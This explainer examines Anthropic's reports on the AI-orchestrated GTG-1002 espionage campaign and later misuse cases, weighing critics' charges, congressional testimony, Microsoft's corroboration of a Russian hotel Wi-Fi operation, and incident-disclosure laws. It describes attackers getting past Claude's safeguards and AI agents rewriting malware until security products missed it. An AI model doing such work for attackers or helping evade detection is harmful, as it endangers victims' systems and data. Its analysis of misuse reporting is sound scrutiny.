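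The two figures measure different things, however. AISI's 16 minutes is how long an expert would need for one task, while Claude's hours in the campaign covered many small tasks that the framework assigned. AISI also says its results understate what models can do, because it limited how much text the model could process. The attackers could accept a success rate below 80%, because they had other targets and a person checking the results. A model of that ability could plausibly have done most of the routine work while making frequent mistakes, which is what Anthropic described.

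The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, still described collaboration between humans and AI as the dominant pattern in cyber operations, both in research and in practice. This fits Klein's account of an operator who reviewed Claude's work between steps better than it fits Anthropic's claim of an attack "largely executed without human intervention".

In Anthropic's June 2026 study of 832 banned accounts, only 54, or 6.5%, had used AI for lateral movement. Most hackers used Claude to prepare for attacks, for example by writing malware, while GTG-1002 also used it inside live networks. Guru and colleagues considered the group's use of AI new because its agent linked so many stages of an attack. By September 2026 Anthropic was describing a broader shift in hackers' use of AI "from assistant to orchestrator".

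The study gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100, although the group used only 30 ATT&CK techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts did. The score combines the threat the attacker poses, how much the AI contributed, and the actual or potential harm. It is not independent confirmation, because Anthropic designed the scoring system and applied it to its own records.

Guru and colleagues also wrote that GTG-1002 had broken into "government and critical infrastructure targets across multiple countries". The November 2025 report had mentioned access to technology companies and government agencies, but not to critical infrastructure. Anthropic did not say which infrastructure it meant, or whether it had found another victim or described a known one differently.

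## Marketing motives and how AI companies report misuse

Some critics suspected Anthropic of advertising Claude, and others suspected it of frightening politicians into regulating its competitors. Anthropic stood to gain in both ways, but that doesn't settle whether the attack happened as described. Its later reporting gave outsiders more to check, although Anthropic is still the only one that can see what the attackers asked Claude to do.

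### The marketing charge

Daniel Card made the accusation of marketing most bluntly, calling Anthropic's report "marketing guff". The report gave the accusation some support by ending with an argument for using Claude in defence, since a reader could conclude that Claude was capable enough to be useful to Chinese spies and was also the best protection against them.

Anthropic made similar points to Congress a month later. In written testimony for a House Committee on Homeland Security hearing, Anthropic's Logan Graham said the attackers had likely chosen Claude for its "advanced coding and agentic capabilities." He added that many of the world's largest cybersecurity companies were already using Anthropic's models, and mentioned an Anthropic tool that checks code for security flaws.

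People who called the report marketing doubted how much the AI had done by itself, but they did not necessarily think AI was useless to hackers. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, which quoted Card, found broad agreement that AI can make hacking much faster. Bob Rudis, a security researcher also quoted there, uses AI for log analysis and reverse engineering.

The Stack also recalled that in 2024 Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, claimed in a post that the company's Opus model could find complex vulnerabilities in source code with "trivial prompting". Sean Heelan, a security researcher, pointed out that in Clinton's own example Opus seemed to have made up both the bug and the fix. Clinton backed down, saying the post was "written for a broad, non-expert audience".

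This episode is better evidence against Anthropic than the company's marketing motive is, because it involves an actual mistake. As with the "thousands of requests per second" claim, someone at Anthropic had overstated Claude's abilities in a post for the general public. But Heelan could catch Clinton's mistake because the example was public, and Anthropic published nothing comparable about GTG-1002.

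### The charge of regulatory capture

Yann LeCun told Senator Chris Murphy that people seeking "regulatory capture" were playing him. LeCun's criticism was about politics rather than sales. He accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to frighten people so that governments would regulate open-source models "out of existence". Anyone can download such models and run them on their own computers, whereas customers can use Claude only through Anthropic or its partners.

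LeCun also had an interest, because rules against open models would have hurt his employer. He was chief AI scientist at Meta, which had released its Llama models for anyone to download. Anyone who doubts the report because of Anthropic's interests has a similar reason to doubt LeCun's explanation of it.

One way to test the accusation is to look at what Anthropic asked for. In written testimony, Graham asked Congress to put government testing of new models on a legal footing, set transparency standards for the largest developers and improve the sharing of threat intelligence. Graham also defended restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, but did not call for limits on open models.

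The chip restrictions fit LeCun's theory best, because they hold back Chinese companies that compete with Anthropic and publish many of the leading open models. Graham argued that the spies used an American model because China lacked the chips to build an equally good one, and that this was why Anthropic was able to catch them. The argument suits a company that sells closed models, but it is partly true, because if the hackers had run an open model on their own machines, its developer would have had no logs to inspect.

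The transparency standards fit the regulatory capture theory less well, because they would apply to Anthropic itself and exempt small developers, whom regulatory capture usually harms.

### What a motive can show

Anthropic's marketing motive is a reason to check its report. The company had the most to gain from exaggerating how new and autonomous the attack was, so those claims may be the ones to check first. It had much less to gain from admitting that Claude made up login credentials, so that admission is easier to believe.

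Anthropic's commercial motive makes its 80–90% figure for Claude's share of the work more doubtful, but hardly affects the claim that an attack took place. Anthropic said it had notified victims and the authorities, any of whom could have contradicted an invented campaign. Overstating Claude's share would have been much less risky, because nobody else had the records.

Anthropic told customers and politicians that spies had got past its own product's safeguards. At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner asked Graham why the company had needed about two weeks to notice. The disclosure is some evidence of good faith, because a company that cared only about its image might have said nothing, but it does not show that the report's figures are right. It also flattered Anthropic by implying that Claude could do the work of a team of skilled hackers.

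### From company report to congressional hearing

On 26 November 2025, less than two weeks after the report came out, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. The committee repeated the 80–90% figure in its letter. Eleven of the letter's twelve footnotes cite Anthropic's report, and the other cites the Wall Street Journal story based partly on Klein's interview.

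The letter credited most of the claims to Anthropic but also said that the incident "demonstrates" what a well-resourced state group can do with American AI. The House Committee on Homeland Security's press release, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), was more careful than Anthropic had been and called the operation "partially autonomous" in its headline.

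Testifying for Anthropic on 17 December, Graham described the 80–90% figure as the share of "the work that previously required humans to do" in his opening statement and as the share of the campaign's "tasks" in his written testimony. Neither quite matches the original report's "tactical work". Graham also repeated Klein's estimate that Claude had done the work of ten people, but called it "preliminary" and specified that one human operator had managed the work. In his written testimony, he restated the limitations Anthropic had already admitted and acknowledged that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new attack techniques.

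Although many specialists doubted the report, some members of Congress went further than Anthropic had. Magaziner accused China of the first known AI-powered cyberattack on the United States. Anthropic had not named any American victim, and it had called the attack a first because humans were so little involved, not because it used AI. Within five weeks of the report, Magaziner and Shri Thanedar, both Democrats, had also cited the threat from China in criticizing President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to the country.

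The claim also spread to academic work. Gorsky (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity*, a paper for a conference in Addis Ababa, wrote that GTG-1002 had "settled a question that had been theoretical until then". Gorsky cited the House committee's call for Amodei to testify as a sign of how serious the episode was. The committee had got its account from Anthropic, so a reader might mistake the two for separate sources.

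### How reporting changed

Anthropic's August 2025 report was in some ways more informative than its later one on GTG-1002. Its main case involved a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organizations in about a month and then demanded ransoms, mostly between $75,000 and $500,000. Anthropic named some of the software involved and described how Claude was used to analyze the victims' finances and set the ransom amounts.

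It also printed examples of the criminal's instructions, Claude's summaries and a ransom note, but labelled them "simulated". They give readers an idea of how the criminal worked with Claude, but because they are reconstructions, they cannot show how often Claude failed or needed correcting. Anthropic gave the technical indicators only to "key partners", as it later did with GTG-1002.

OpenAI published its own report on misuse in October 2025. According to The Stack, it mapped the attackers' behaviour to MITRE ATT&CK, which Anthropic did not do for GTG-1002 until the following June. OpenAI's claims were also more modest. For example, it reported that attackers had used its models to write "basic" prototypes of command-and-control software, which sends orders to infected computers. That takes less proof than a claim that an AI ran most of an espionage campaign.

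Anthropic's September 2026 report largely met the critics' demands. It described several hacking campaigns at length and published IoCs, whose absence had caused much of the anger in 2025. In *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, Martin (2026) wrote that security experts had largely applauded the report. Martin judged it more useful to defenders than OpenAI's reports because it included IoCs and detailed analysis.

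Anthropic was also more specific about who some attackers were. It described one group as Chinese-speaking operators "likely residing in Changsha", two of them computer students at a university in Hunan, and did not claim they worked for the state. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, the group's automated search for software flaws found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

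Anthropic gave no overall figures on misuse, as Martin noted. It wrote that the cases it described "aren't typical misuse" and that it had picked the most notable and novel ones. Selecting cases this way is sensible for warning defenders about new methods, but it is a poor way to measure a trend. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to "every class of actors we investigated". Readers cannot tell whether such attacks are common without knowing how many cases Anthropic left out. Its June study of 832 banned accounts helps a little, but it covers only hackers Anthropic caught.

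Some claims about autonomy were as hard to check as before. In one case, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for data theft and extortion, stole more than 2,100 sets of login tokens in about 34 hours. Anthropic wrote that AI agents "performed nearly all of the work", again without explaining how it had measured this.

The commercial and political interests also remained. Anthropic stressed that its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, had played no part in the cases except for one involving distillation, which means training one model on another's output. It accused seven Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude without permission, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, which make well-known open models. That week the NSA, CISA and the FBI also accused Chinese companies of systematically distilling American models, CyberScoop reported. Anthropic's accusation helps the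 company but may well be right, though it is unclear how much of the agencies' evidence came from AI companies.

### GTG-20006 and what Microsoft saw

The Russian espionage case in the September report, which Anthropic calls GTG-20006, shows how much outsiders can confirm when they have their own evidence. Anthropic found that the group targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies and defence companies. The hackers copied emails from at least two makers of drone parts and stole the software development kit for a drone's vision system.

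They also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi. They changed DNS records, which tell a computer where to find a website, to send guests' traffic to their own servers and offer the guests malware. AI agents tested this malware against security products and rewrote it until it went undetected. Anthropic wrote that people stepped in mainly to adjust the instructions behind these automated workflows.

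Microsoft (2026) described the hotel attacks in July, six weeks before Anthropic's report. It attributed them to Storm-2945, which it considers part of Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments have tied to Russia's foreign intelligence service. It published domain names, server addresses and file hashes, along with searches its customers could run on their own systems.

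Anthropic and Microsoft were almost certainly describing the same operation. Both reported manipulated hotel Wi-Fi, malware posing as updates, and phishing that abused a legitimate Microsoft sign-in process. Both also found malware that stopped security software from updating. Anthropic listed a Windows program called CloudSyncSvc, and Microsoft found malware that installed itself as "Cloud Sync Service".

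Microsoft also supported the claim that the group used AI, writing that AI had assisted "a significant portion of these operations", but it did not name a model or give a percentage. Its most concrete evidence was a script whose tidy style and full comments suggested that an AI might have helped write it. Microsoft saw the hackers changing their malware rapidly, which fits Anthropic's account of agents rewriting it, but programmers working quickly could have done the same.

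Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with the investigation, so it was not a fully independent source either. The security firm ReliaQuest, which had reported part of the campaign about a week earlier, thought the hackers wanted the accounts of business travellers, while Anthropic thought they were particularly interested in people connected to Ukraine. Both could be true if each company saw different victims.

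Even so, this is far more support than GTG-1002 has received. A sceptic could examine the malware and confirm from Microsoft's evidence that the hotel attacks took place, without trusting Anthropic.

### Who holds the logs, and who must report

Microsoft could study the malware and the servers, but only Anthropic could see what the hackers had asked Claude to do. The same will be true of most attacks that use a closed model. Victims and security firms can confirm that a break-in happened, but they have to rely on the company's account of how much of the work the AI did. The company also decides which cases to publish and how much to reveal.

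David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works on security at Google, worried that companies might stop publishing misuse reports. After the September report, Agranovich predicted that some news stories would say Claude had been used for something bad without mentioning that Anthropic had found and stopped it. According to Martin, Agranovich wrote, "If we don't incentivize (or require) companies to share this stuff, they'll stop".

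It is reasonable to worry that harsh criticism will discourage companies from reporting misuse, because a company that keeps quiet avoids bad headlines and awkward questions from Congress. But ten months after the harsh reception in 2025, Anthropic published a longer report with much of the evidence that critics had found missing. It is unknown whether the criticism led to this.

California now requires AI developers to disclose some incidents, though probably not ones like GTG-1002. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A cyberattack would normally count only if it contributed to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage. The AI must also have acted with "no meaningful human oversight". Nothing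 in Anthropic's account suggests harm on that scale, and the human approvals it described would probably count as oversight. The law's other categories cover theft of a model, loss of control over one, and a model that deceives its own developer.

The law also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, although it encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller ones. Even a reportable attack might not become public, because the reports are exempt from California's public-records law. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, the office will instead give the governor and legislature an anonymized yearly summary.

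Another provision, closer to the critics' complaint, forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. It would probably not cover an inflated estimate of how much work Claude did, because it uses the same high threshold for catastrophe and exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, too late for any of these cases. It will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). If New York interprets "critical safety incidents" as narrowly as California does, a campaign like GTG-1002 would fall outside its law too, and the company would still decide whether to disclose it.
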